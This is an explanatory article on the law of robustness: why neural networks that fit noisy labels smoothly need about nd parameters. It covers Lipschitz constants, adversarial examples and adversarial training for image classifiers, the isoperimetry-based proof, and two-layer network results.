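# The law of robustness: why neural networks need more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all

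## Fitting data and fitting it smoothly

The law of robustness is a theorem in machine learning theory that relates a model's size to its smoothness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a model that fits noisy data closely, errors included, either has many more parameters (adjustable numbers) than the fit alone requires or has an output that changes steeply somewhere in response to a tiny change in the input. Image classifiers are prone to such steep changes. An alteration too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into an absurd one. The theorem therefore suggested that these classifiers are too small and that enlarging them would fix the problem.

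### Parameters and the classical count

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input and returns an output. Each input is a list of d numbers, where d is the dimension of the input. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, are grids of 28 by 28 grey values, so d = 784. Images in CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. A training example is an input x_i with its label y_i, the output the model should give, and n is the number of examples. The p parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a neural network, they are mostly weights on the connections between simple units. Each choice of weights gives one classifier, as Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, and learning is a search among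 these classifiers.

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including wrong ones, so that f(x_i) = y_i for all n examples. This generally takes about n parameters, because each example gives one equation that the parameters must satisfy. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and height, and can fit any two points that are not stacked vertically. A parabola has three and can fit any three such points. Neural networks roughly follow this rule. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. For MNIST, that is 120,784 parameters.

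Networks used in practice have long had more parameters than this number. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a small version of Google's Inception, had 1,649,402 parameters for 50,000 training images, or about 33 per image. It fitted every training label and classified about 86% of new images correctly. When they trained the same network on random labels, it again fitted every training label but did no better than guessing on new images. The network was therefore able to memorize random labels, yet when trained on the true labels it learned something that applied to new images.

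Overparameterization means having many more parameters than training examples. Classical statistics doesn't guarantee that such a flexible model will do well on new data, and researchers usually expected it to do badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the search for an explanation of why such models can do well anyway as still unsettled. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that neural networks are not special in this respect, and reproduces harmless overfitting with simple linear models. The classical count doesn't help settle this dispute, because it gives the number of parameters that suffices for a fit but doesn't explain what the other 32 per image are for. Bubeck and Sellke offer what they call a partial explanation, which is that a smooth fit requires the extra parameters.

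### What a Lipschitz constant guarantees

A function can fit every training point and still swing wildly between them. In *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020) start from the reasonable goal of making predictions at new inputs stable, so that a small change in x makes only a small change in f(x).

The Lipschitz constant puts a number on this. For every pair of different inputs x and x′, divide the change in output by the distance between the inputs:

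|f(x) − f(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest value this ratio takes over all pairs (strictly, the smallest number that no pair exceeds). If the function is differentiable and its domain has no holes or dents, L equals the steepest slope anywhere in the domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Here, a smooth function is one with a small L.

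Now take a classifier that decides between two classes by the sign of a score, and suppose it gives some image x a score of +1. The label flips when the score reaches 0. Add a perturbation δ, a list of small changes to the d input numbers. By the definition of L, the score can fall by at most L times the length of δ, so

f(x + δ) ≥ 1 − L‖δ‖

and the right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 1/L. No perturbation shorter than 1/L can flip the label, whatever its direction and however cleverly someone has chosen it.

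With L = 1 the safe distance is 1. If grey values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a distance of 1 is enough to turn a single MNIST pixel from black to white, or to shift all 784 pixels by 1/28 each, which is about nine of the 255 grey steps in an ordinary image file. With L = 28 the safe distance shrinks to 1/28, or about 0.036. Spread over the whole digit, that allows a shift of a third of one grey step per pixel, too small for the file to record. (The value 28 is the square root of 784. The square root of the dimension is the scale of steepness that the law assigns to models with barely enough parameters to fit.)

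The numerator in 1/L is 1 because the score was +1. Multiplying the function by ten multiplies both the score and L by ten, so the safe distance doesn't change. The safe distance therefore depends on the margin divided by L. With more than two classes, the margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the safe Euclidean distance as that gap divided by √2·L. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes how to tighten such guarantees by directly bounding the slope of the difference between two class scores. The cruder method assumes that the winning score falls and the rival scores rise as fast as possible.

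A small L rules out harmful small perturbations, but a large L does not mean that the data points have any, because L is a worst case over all pairs of possible inputs, and nearly all of those inputs are static that resembles no photograph. For example, a score on a line might equal −1 everywhere left of 0 and +1 everywhere right of 0.01, with a straight ramp between. Its Lipschitz constant is 200, so the guaranteed safe distance is 0.005, but a data point at 3 is safe out to a distance of almost 3.

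A bound on L over the whole space is therefore a stricter requirement than stability near typical inputs, and the gap between the two can be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can interpolate the data while its squared slope, averaged over the distribution of inputs, is exponentially small. No law would hold for that average, so their theorem concerns the steepest slope. A proof that a function is steep somewhere does not, on its own, show that ordinary photographs are easy to corrupt.

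### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and their experiments showed that ordinary photographs are easy to alter in this way. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, classified correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a label of their choosing. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled every one of them an ostrich.

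Random noise does much less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. So a model can do well on a test set, even a noisy one, while harmful inputs lie close to nearly every image in it.

Szegedy and colleagues also bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, which is the most that the layer can amplify a change. Multiplying their bounds for the eight layers with weights gives roughly 790,000, which would put the guaranteed safe distance at about a millionth for a score of +1. They cautioned that the true constant may be far lower than this kind of upper bound, and that a large bound does not establish that adversarial examples exist.

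Researchers mostly use one of two measures to define "slightly". The first is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is also the distance used to define L above. The second is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many values change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers with a fixed limit for each measure. On CIFAR-10, the limits are a Euclidean length of 0.5 and a largest change of 8/255, or eight steps on an ordinary colour scale. The second limit lets an attacker change an image more, since moving all 3,072 values by eight steps gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7.

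The gap between the two measures grows with the dimension, and in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed this as a cause of adversarial examples. Consider a weighted sum of 784 pixels in which every weight is +1/28 or −1/28. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. If each pixel changes by an imperceptible 1/28 in the direction that lowers the sum, each change lowers it by only 1/784, but together they lower it by 1, enough to take a score from +1 to 0. On real photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues altered the output of GoogLeNet, another large image network, by changing each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

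Adversarial training is the standard defence. It trains the model on images perturbed, within a fixed small distance, to make its error as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave the method its usual form, a minimum over a maximum, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For each training image, an inner search repeatedly changes the image in small steps that increase the model's error, bringing it back within the allowed distance whenever a step goes too far. An outer step then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the resulting image.

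On MNIST they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran against it. Training with random noise protects a network much less than adversarial training does. Goodfellow and colleagues tested both methods on a different network, allowing changes of up to 0.25 per pixel. The error rate on adversarial digits was 86.2% after training on randomly shifted pixel values and 17.9% after adversarial training.

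Figures like that 89.3% are robust accuracies, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation tried within a fixed distance. The most robust CIFAR-10 model surveyed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reached 75.28% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. Without any attack, it scored 93.6%, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5%.

Robust accuracy measured with the attacks tried is an upper limit on the true figure, and sometimes a loose one, because a stronger attack may find errors that those attacks missed. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Their standard battery of four attacks cut it to 18.5%, and restarting one of those attacks 30 times cut it to 7.4%. A known Lipschitz constant gives a lower limit, because it certifies some images as safe against every attack. The two approaches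 give consistent results. For a fixed network design, Croce and colleagues found that ordinary training yields markedly less smooth classifiers than robust training does.

### Noise in the labels

The theorem also depends on how noisy the labels are. Some labels are wrong, and some inputs are ambiguous enough that two careful people would label them differently. The noise level σ² is the part of the labels' variance that cannot be predicted from the inputs. It equals E[Var(y|x)], the variance of the label for a fixed input, averaged over inputs.

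Suppose the correct labels are +1 and −1, and one in ten is flipped at random. An image whose correct label is +1 then has the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. The average label is 0.8 and the variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. By symmetry, the other class has the same variance, so the noise level σ² is 0.36. Without information about which labels were flipped, the best a model can do is output 0.8 or −0.8, which gives a mean squared error of 0.36. A model with a training error of 0.1 has fitted below the noise level, which on a large training set means it has fitted many of the flipped labels. A model that interpolates the data has a training error of 0 and has fitted all of them.

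Large networks readily fit noisy labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced a growing fraction of CIFAR-10 labels with random classes, and their networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while errors on new images rose steadily. The noise is essential to any lower bound on size. If the labels followed a simple smooth rule exactly, a small model could express that rule and fit them both accurately and smoothly. Randomly changed labels follow no rule, so a model has to store them one by one.

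Smooth interpolation means fitting the training data with error below the noise level, using a function whose Lipschitz constant L stays under a fixed bound as n and d grow. No model can do this if examples with different labels lie too close together, since fitting two examples labelled +1 and −1 at a distance r requires L to be at least 2/r. When the examples are well separated, smooth functions through all of them exist, but a model with p parameters may not be able to express one.

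In 2020, Bubeck and colleagues conjectured how many parameters a two-layer network needs to fit data smoothly. A 2021 theorem covers a far wider range of models. According to the theorem, fitting n data points in d dimensions smoothly takes roughly nd parameters, whereas fitting them without requiring smoothness takes about n. This raises the question of whether current models are brittle because they have too few parameters, in which case larger models could be expected to overcome the problem.

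## The theorem and its proof

The 2020 conjecture covered only two-layer networks and assumed inputs whose coordinates follow independent bell curves. Bubeck and Sellke relaxed both restrictions. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients* (2021), conference chairs Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues listed their paper among six award winners and called its theory "simple and elegant". Bubeck and Sellke published a sharper version in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2023. The proof is short and, apart from one fact about high-dimensional geometry, mostly counting. Amin Karbasi of Yale described it as "very elementary" in Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Why Bigger Neural Networks Do Better* (2022).

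### Assumptions and conclusion

The n training examples come independently from one distribution, and their labels lie between −1 and 1. The model is a class of functions, one for each setting of the p parameters.

The theorem has three assumptions. First, the parameters must be at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them must not change the output too much. Some limit of this kind is necessary because Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the law by using enormous weights. Second, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, or come from a mixture of distributions that each satisfy it. Third, the noise level σ² must be positive.

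Then, with high probability over the draw of the training data, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least about

L ≥ ε · √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. Here ε is the margin by which the model fits below the noise level. The journal version replaces ε with ε/σ, which is larger because σ is at most 1. For a model that interpolates labels of which one in ten is flipped, ε = σ² = 0.36, so the factor in front of the root is 0.36 in the conference version and 0.6 in the journal version.

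The bound must hold for every function in the class because training picks a function after seeing the data, and a bound on a function fixed in advance would not apply to it. The theorem does not depend on the training algorithm. If a class has too few parameters, it contains no smooth function that fits the noisy data, so no optimizer can find one.

### Isoperimetry on the sphere

The unit sphere in d dimensions is the set of all points at distance 1 from the origin. The squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d, which is 1/28 for d = 784. When d is large, nearly the whole surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever axis is chosen.

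The name comes from the old problem of finding the shape with the shortest boundary for its size. Among all regions that cover half the sphere, a hemisphere has the shortest boundary, and it also grows the least when one adds every point within a given distance of it. Even so, for d = 784, adding all points within 0.2 of the hemisphere leaves out less than a millionth of the sphere's surface, and doing the same to any other region that covers half the sphere leaves out no more than that.

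It follows that a smooth function on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant on almost all of it. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L. The region where f is at or below its median covers at least half the sphere, so nearly all points lie within 0.2 of it. At those points, f exceeds its median by at most 0.2 · L. By the same argument, f falls below its median by at most 0.2 · L at nearly all points.

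Bubeck and Sellke turn this property into a definition. A distribution satisfies isoperimetry with constant c if, for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−d t² / (2cL²))

where E[f] is the average of f over the distribution. For the unit sphere, c is about 1. With d = 784 and L = 1, the formula limits the chance of a deviation of 0.2 or more to about three in ten million. With L = 28, the two factors of 784 cancel and leave 2 exp(−t²/2), which is above 1 at t = 1 and so rules out nothing. Functions can vary freely between −1 and 1 only once L is of order √d, and this is where the root of the dimension in the law comes from.

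Bell-curve distributions with variance 1/d in each coordinate also satisfy isoperimetry with a constant c that does not grow with d. So do solid cubes of diameter 1 and, suitably scaled, surfaces that curve inwards everywhere like a sphere. For the first two, as for the sphere, a typical input has length of order 1, which sets the units of L. Without assuming isoperimetry, Wu, Huang and Zhang obtained a bound of only about √(n/p) in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), which lacks the factor of d inside the root.

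### The chance that one smooth function fits

Earlier attempts at the two-layer conjecture tried to measure the size of the set of two-layer networks. Bubeck and Sellke instead started from a single function and worked out how likely it is to fit the data by chance.

Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1, with no relation to the inputs, and fix a function f with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. If the average of f is zero or negative, then f can equal +1 at an input only by exceeding its average by at least 1. By isoperimetry, the chance of this at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²), leaving out constants. If the average is positive, the same limit applies to the value −1. Either way, one of the two labels is hard for f to produce, and about half of the n examples have that label. The inputs are independent, so the chances multiply, and the probability that f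 fits all n examples is at most about

exp(−nd/L²)

again leaving out constants in the exponent.

For comparison, a function that outputs only +1 or −1, with no smoothness constraint, matches n coin flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or exp(−0.69n). With n = 60,000 this is about exp(−42,000), while the estimate for a smooth function with L = 1 and d = 784 is about exp(−47,000,000). Both probabilities are tiny, but a large class contains many functions that could match, and the exponent determines how large the class must be before one of them is likely to.

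### From one function to the whole class

If a class contains N functions, each with Lipschitz constant at most L, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This is the union bound, and here it gives

N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

where log is the natural logarithm. The result is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². For functions that can jump, the same calculation requires log N to be at least 0.69n. So if log N is roughly the number of parameters, one argument yields both the classical count of about n parameters for any fit and the larger count of about nd for a smooth one.

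The proof must also cover the case where nearly all the coin flips come up the same, since a constant function would then fit almost perfectly. This case is very unlikely, and because it depends only on the labels, its probability enters the calculation once and is not multiplied by N.

A network's parameters usually range over a continuum, which gives infinitely many functions. Bubeck and Sellke replace the continuum with a finite grid of parameter settings. The grid is so fine that each smooth function in the class has a neighbour on it whose output differs by at most ε/6 at every input. Swapping a function for its neighbour raises the squared training error by at most ε/2, so a neighbour of a good fit still has error below the noise level. The neighbour must be smooth too, but a function can stay within ε/6 of a smooth one while wiggling rapidly, so the grid points must come from the settings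 that give smooth functions.

The number of grid points is at most (60WJ/ε)^p, where W is the width of the region that the parameters occupy and J is the largest ratio of a change in output to a change in the parameters. Hence

log N ≤ p · log(60WJ/ε)

which is p times a modest factor as long as W and J are polynomial in n and d. Even if 60WJ/ε is a trillion, its logarithm is only 28. If the weights could be exponentially large, the logarithm could grow as fast as n or d and cancel the whole effect. For two-layer networks the restriction on the weights turns out to be nearly unnecessary, as Shmalo proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026).

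A computer stores each parameter with limited precision, so the class is finite even without a grid. If each parameter takes 16 bits, it has 65,536 possible values, and log N is 11.1 · p.

Setting log N equal to p, apart from the logarithmic factor, and solving log N ≥ nd/L² for L gives L ≥ √(nd/p).

### From coin flips to noisy labels

Real labels are mostly predictable, and training rarely brings the error to exactly zero. To handle this, write g(x) for the average label at input x, the best possible prediction, and z_i = y_i − g(x_i) for the noise in the i-th label. Bubeck and Sellke show that a model can fit below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with this noise. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, gives a particularly clean version of the step. For each example,

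(f(x_i) − y_i)² = (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² − 2 z_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i)) + z_i²

We now average over the n examples. The left-hand side is at most σ² − ε by assumption. With high probability, the average of z_i² is at least σ² − ε/4. The average of (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² cannot be negative. Rearranging gives that the average of z_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i)) is at least 3ε/8.

In the example with one label in ten flipped, an image whose correct label is +1 has g = 0.8. Its noise is 0.2 when the label is right and −1.8 when it is wrong. A model that outputs g everywhere has zero correlation with the noise, while an interpolating model has f − g = z at every training point, so its correlation is the average of z², or 0.36.

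A smooth function f chosen in advance falls far short of that figure. The difference f(x_i) − g(x_i) is the sum of three parts: the deviation of f from its own average, the average itself, and −g(x_i). The noise averages to zero at each input, so its correlations with g and with the constant E[f] are only of order 1/√n. These estimates hold for whichever f training produces, because clipping f's outputs to the range of the labels keeps E[f] between −1 and 1, and clipping can only improve the fit and the smoothness. Nearly all the required correlation must therefore come from the deviation f(x_i) − E[f], which isoperimetry limits to about L/√d at a typical input. Over n independent examples, the products of this deviation with the noise largely cancel, leaving a correlation of order L/√(nd).

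With n = 60,000, d = 784, L = 1 and noise of size 0.6, a typical correlation is at most about 0.00009. An interpolating model needs 0.36, roughly 4,000 times as much. In general, a correlation of size ε is ε√(nd)/L times the typical one, and the chance of such a deviation falls exponentially in the square of that ratio:

exp(−ε² nd/L²)

up to constants. The union bound and the grid then work as they did for coin flips, and the result is L ≥ ε√(nd/p).

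The argument also shows how much variety in the data the theorem allows. In a mixture, each component might be one kind of image, and isoperimetry holds only within a component. A smooth function can then be nearly constant at +1 on one component and nearly constant at −1 on another. It can therefore distinguish well-separated classes without extra parameters, but it needs them to fit the random errors within each class. With k components, the function can have k different averages instead of one, which allows a correlation with the noise of about √(k/n). This is harmless while k is much smaller than n. The journal version allows up to about n/log n components, according to the restatement in *No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024). If every training example were its own component, the function could match each noisy label with a separate average, and the argument would fail.

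### The curve for a dataset the size of MNIST

Ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor ε, the law is L = √(nd/p). For n = 60,000 and d = 784, nd is 47,040,000, which gives the following values.

| Parameters p | Parameters per example | Smallest L | Guaranteed safe distance 1/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 | 28 | 0.036 |
| 240,000 | 4 | 14 | 0.071 |
| 960,000 | 16 | 7 | 0.14 |
| 2,940,000 | 49 | 4 | 0.25 |
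| 11,760,000 | 196 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 47,040,000 | 784 | 1 | 1 |

The safe distance assumes a score of +1 or −1 and is measured in units where a typical input has length 1. A typical coordinate then has size 1/28, so a change of length 1/L, spread evenly, alters each coordinate by a fraction 1/L of its typical size. With one parameter per example, a model's label can be guaranteed to stay the same only for changes of up to about 4% of that size. For a model on the last row, the label could in principle be guaranteed for changes as large as the coordinates themselves.

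Halving L always takes four times as many parameters, so each halving adds more parameters than the last. Going from L = 28 to L = 14 takes 180,000 more parameters, while going from 2 to 1 takes 35 million more. The curve starts near p = n because a class with far fewer parameters contains no function that fits the data. Peter proves, following an observation by Wu, Huang and Zhang, that fitting below the noise level by a margin ε takes about nε² parameters however steep the function is, again up to constants and logarithms.

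These numbers describe how L scales, and the proved inequality is far weaker at this size. The conference version has the explicit form

L ≥ (ε / (512√c)) · √( nd / (p log(60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)) )

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. For p = n = 60,000, d = 784 and ε = 0.36, the right-hand side is below 0.02 even without the logarithms. Any function that outputs both +1 and −1 somewhere on the unit sphere has L of at least 1, because no two points there are more than 2 apart, so in this case the theorem adds nothing. With p = n and ε = 0.36, its bound would exceed 1 only for inputs of more than two million dimensions, and the logarithm raises that threshold further.

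The sample must also be large. Peter's version of the theorem requires nε² to be at least 4,096 · log(16/δ). For a failure probability of 1% and ε = 0.36, that means about 233,000 examples, nearly four times as many as MNIST has. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that MNIST needs at least 47 million parameters. But neither Peter nor Bubeck and Sellke tried to make the constants small, so the table may be much closer to the truth than the proved inequality.

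### A smooth fit with about nd parameters

Bubeck and Sellke use an explicit construction to check whether the scaling is right. Two random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are usually about √2 apart, and for d = 784 the chance that a given pair is closer than 1 is below 10⁻⁴¹. Among 60,000 points there are 1.8 billion pairs, so almost certainly none is that close.

Now place a bump at each training point, with height equal to its label:

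f(x) = y₁ · b(‖x − x₁‖) + … + y_n · b(‖x − x_n‖)

where b is 1 at distance 0 and falls to 0 by distance 1. At each training point, only its own bump contributes, so f fits every label, including the wrong ones. A simple choice for b is a cone that reaches 0 at distance 1/2. The cones then do not overlap, and with labels of +1 and −1 the function has a Lipschitz constant of 2 in any dimension.

Specifying this function requires storing the d coordinates and the label of each training point, which is n(d + 1) numbers, or 47.1 million for the MNIST figures. The lower bound on p for a smooth fit is therefore tight up to constants and logarithmic factors. Since the training inputs consist of nd numbers, a model that fits noisy labels smoothly needs about as many parameters as there are numbers in its training set.

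Smaller models can use the same construction after projecting every input onto a subspace of dimension m = p/n, chosen in advance. Each centre then takes m numbers, so the function takes about nm = p. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(d/m), so the bumps must be narrower and steeper by the same factor, and L grows to about √(d/m) = √(nd/p). With m = 196, for example, distances halve, L doubles and the function needs 11.8 million parameters. This construction covers the rest of the curve down to p slightly above n. It fails at p = n because 60,000 points projected onto a single line lie almost on top of one another.

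The construction is a lookup table that outputs 0 away from the training points. Isoperimetry forces similar behavior on every smooth model. Within one component of the data, a function with L near 1 is nearly constant on new inputs, so it can match conflicting noisy labels only in small regions around the training points. In a mixture, the constant for each component may well be the right answer, but that depends on the model, and the law does not determine it.

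### Depth, shared weights and small copies of large networks

Applied to a neural network, the theorem needs an estimate of J, which measures how sharply the output responds to the parameters. In a network with D layers, a change in an early weight passes through all the later layers, and each can amplify it. J can therefore grow exponentially with D, and its logarithm grows in proportion to D. The bound becomes

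L ≥ √(nd/(Dp))

for a model well below the noise level, up to logarithms. At face value this favours deep networks over wide ones with the same number of parameters, since going from 10 layers to 100 would lower the bound by a factor of about three.

Bubeck and Sellke doubt that depth helps in this way. Let B be the product of the layers' largest amplifications, counting any layer that shrinks its input as 1. If the class contains only networks with B below some limit, log B replaces D in the bound. For AlexNet, whose layer bounds multiply to roughly 790,000, log B is about 13.6. B is also an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so keeping B small helps keep the network smooth, and several training methods do this. Depth would provide a real advantage only if some deep networks had a true Lipschitz constant exponentially smaller than B, and Bubeck and Sellke knew of no such example.

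Many image networks use the same weight in many places. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image, so a 3-by-3 filter applied at all 784 positions of an MNIST digit has 7,056 connections but only 9 parameters. The filter adds 9 to the parameter count in the law, because the grid argument runs over distinct parameters. The number of places where each parameter is used affects only the logarithm.

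Counting parameters takes more care in sparse networks, where most weights are zero. If someone chooses which weights to keep before seeing the data, only those weights count. If the choice depends on the data, it can store information too. There are about 2 to the power 286,000 ways to choose which 5% of a million weights to keep, so the pattern of zeros can hold up to 286,000 bits on top of the 50,000 remaining values. The journal version by Bubeck and Sellke covers the worst case, in which the effective number of parameters is the number of nonzero weights times a logarithmic factor.

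Kumar and colleagues sharpened this by measuring how much the pattern of nonzero weights depends on the data. Their effective parameter count is the number of nonzero weights plus the mutual information between the pattern and the training set, which is the number of bits that one provides about the other. They use this count to explain why it is hard to prune a network well, or remove many of its weights, before training. After training, one can often remove most weights without losing accuracy, and sparse networks that would train just as well exist near the starting point. But methods that try to find these networks before training barely beat removing weights at random. Kumar and colleagues argue that a pattern chosen before training contains little information about the data and so adds little to the effective parameter count, while a pattern found through training adds more. In their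 experiments, networks pruned with the help of full training had more capacity at the same sparsity. The link to accuracy remains a conjecture, since the theorem limits only how smoothly a network can fit noise.

The theorem also applies to distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one, because it covers every function that the small network can express, however its parameters were chosen. Suppose a network with 47 million parameters fits the data smoothly and is distilled into one with 600,000. If the copy still fits the noisy labels well below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least about 9 by the scaling in the table, however smooth the original was.

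The small copy can still be smooth if it reproduces only the predictable part of the large network's behaviour, not the noise. Its training error is then near σ², so the law does not apply to it. The law also does not apply to a model whose training stops once the error reaches the noise level, an exception that Bubeck and Sellke point out. The need for nd parameters therefore comes from requiring both smoothness and memorized noise, and a designer who wants a small robust model can try to avoid the memorization.

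### The law as a generalization bound

The proof limits how well smooth functions can correlate with random noise, a quantity learning theorists have long used to predict performance on new data. If each training input gets a random sign, +1 or −1, some function in a given class will correlate best with the signs. The average of this best correlation over random choices of signs is the Rademacher complexity of the class. If it is small, no function in the class can do much better on the training data than on new data, because doing so would require fitting chance patterns in the sample.

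For a finite class of N functions with values between −1 and 1, the standard estimate is about √(log N/n), or √(p/n) with log N close to p. This is useless once p exceeds n. Bubeck and Sellke show that for functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, on isoperimetric inputs, the complexity is at most about

L · √(p/(nd))

or 1/√n if that is larger. With n = 60,000, d = 784, p = 600,000 and L = 1, the standard estimate is 3.2, which means nothing for errors between 0 and 1. The new one is 0.11. Their bound also holds for any bounded loss that does not change too steeply with the output, whereas the direct proof is specific to squared error.

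This bound implies the law of robustness. No model can have an expected squared error below σ² on new data, so a model with training error σ² − ε has an error at least ε higher on new data. Up to constants, the bound limits that gap to L√(p/(nd)), so L must be at least ε√(nd/p).

The bound supports the claim that smoothness is sufficient for generalization while p is well below nd. This is narrower than Bubeck's statement to Quanta Magazine that robustness "seems like a prerequisite to generalization". At about p = nd, the bound stops guaranteeing generalization for functions with L = 1, and these functions become able to interpolate noisy labels. The theorem therefore gives a reason to build models that large but doesn't guarantee how they will perform on new inputs.

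A classifier's final output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces L with the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier changes its answer. Consider a finite class of N classifiers, with log N = p at least n and mild conditions on the shape of the decision regions. If one of them fits its training data better than any classifier in the class fits the whole distribution on average, its average distance is at most about √(p/(nd)). This bound never falls below order 1/√d, and its constant grows as the margin of the fit shrinks. With p = n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d, which is about 1/28 for MNIST's dimension. Keeping the distance from shrinking as d grows again requires p to be at least of order nd.

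This is an average over inputs, so it is closer to what robustness tests measure than a worst-case slope is. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, von Berg and colleagues found that both the average distance and test accuracy increased with the width of the network. But a large average distance does not by itself make a classifier useful. A classifier that outputs +1 everywhere except in small balls around the training images labelled −1 also has one, though it has learned nothing about new images.

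## Two-layer networks and the size of the weights

The law of robustness began as a conjecture about one of the simplest kinds of neural network. A two-layer network with k neurons computes

f(x) = a₁ψ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_kψ(w_k·x + b_k)

Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the d input numbers, adds a constant b and passes the result through a fixed function ψ, called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network has k(d + 2) parameters, or roughly kd. With p = kd, the law's √(nd/p) becomes √(n/k).

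Bubeck and colleagues conjectured this bound in 2020 for random points on the unit sphere with coin-flip labels. They proposed that, with high probability, every two-layer network with k neurons that fits all n labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least c√(n/k), where c is a fixed constant. The conjecture allows any activation with a finite Lipschitz constant and puts no limit on the weights. The general theorem of 2021 does not settle the conjecture, because the theorem assumes weights of at most polynomial size.

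### One neuron per example

Since each neuron has about d parameters, about n/d neurons are enough to fit n labels. For a dataset the size of MNIST, that is 77 neurons. Under the conjecture, such a network would have a Lipschitz constant of around √d, or 28. Reducing it to a fixed constant would take about 60,000 neurons, one for each training image.

With that many neurons, a smooth fit is easy to write down:

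f(x) = 10y₁ · ReLU(x₁·x − 0.9) + … + 10y_n · ReLU(x_n·x − 0.9)

This construction writes the lookup table of bumps as a network. Each neuron is zero outside a small cap around its own training point, and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 10. The conjecture implies that no two-layer network can be comparably smooth with far fewer neurons.

For smaller networks, Bubeck and colleagues had each neuron fit a group of n/k examples with the same label. The Lipschitz constant of this construction grows like n/k, up to a logarithmic factor, which is faster than √(n/k). With one neuron for every 16 examples, n/k is 16 and √(n/k) is 4. They conjectured that some activation achieves √(n/k) over the whole range of network sizes. For the smallest networks, they proved this, up to a logarithmic factor in the size, for approximate fits with the activation t^q, where q is even and n is close to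 d^q.

### Special cases and experiments

Bubeck and colleagues proved several weaker versions of the lower bound. One replaces the Lipschitz constant with a standard upper bound on it, the length of the vector of output weights times the largest amplification of the first layer. For networks without the constants b and with an activation such as ReLU, this product must be at least √(n/k). But the product doesn't depend on which neurons are active at a given input, so it can be far above the true Lipschitz constant. A large product therefore doesn't prove that the function is steep anywhere.

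They also proved the conjecture when n is close to d. The output of a network with k neurons depends only on k weighted sums of the input. Two random training points are about √2 apart, but when k is less than d, only about √(2k/d) of that distance lies in directions that affect the output. If the two labels differ, the output must change by 2 over this shorter distance, so L is at least about √(2d/k). For d = 784 and k = 49, this bound is about 5.7. Training can choose the k directions after seeing the data, but no choice can make the shorter distance much longer for most pairs at once. The argument gives a bound of order √(d/k) rather than the conjectured √(n/k), so for an MNIST-sized dataset the bound is too weak by a factor of about nine, and it is not useful once k exceeds 784.

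For polynomial activations of degree q, they obtained a bound of order √(n/d^(q−1)). This matches the conjecture when n is about d^q and the network has about n/d neurons, the fewest that can fit the data. With the activation t² and no constants b, the bound is √(nd)/k, which is at least as strong as the conjecture for every useful k.

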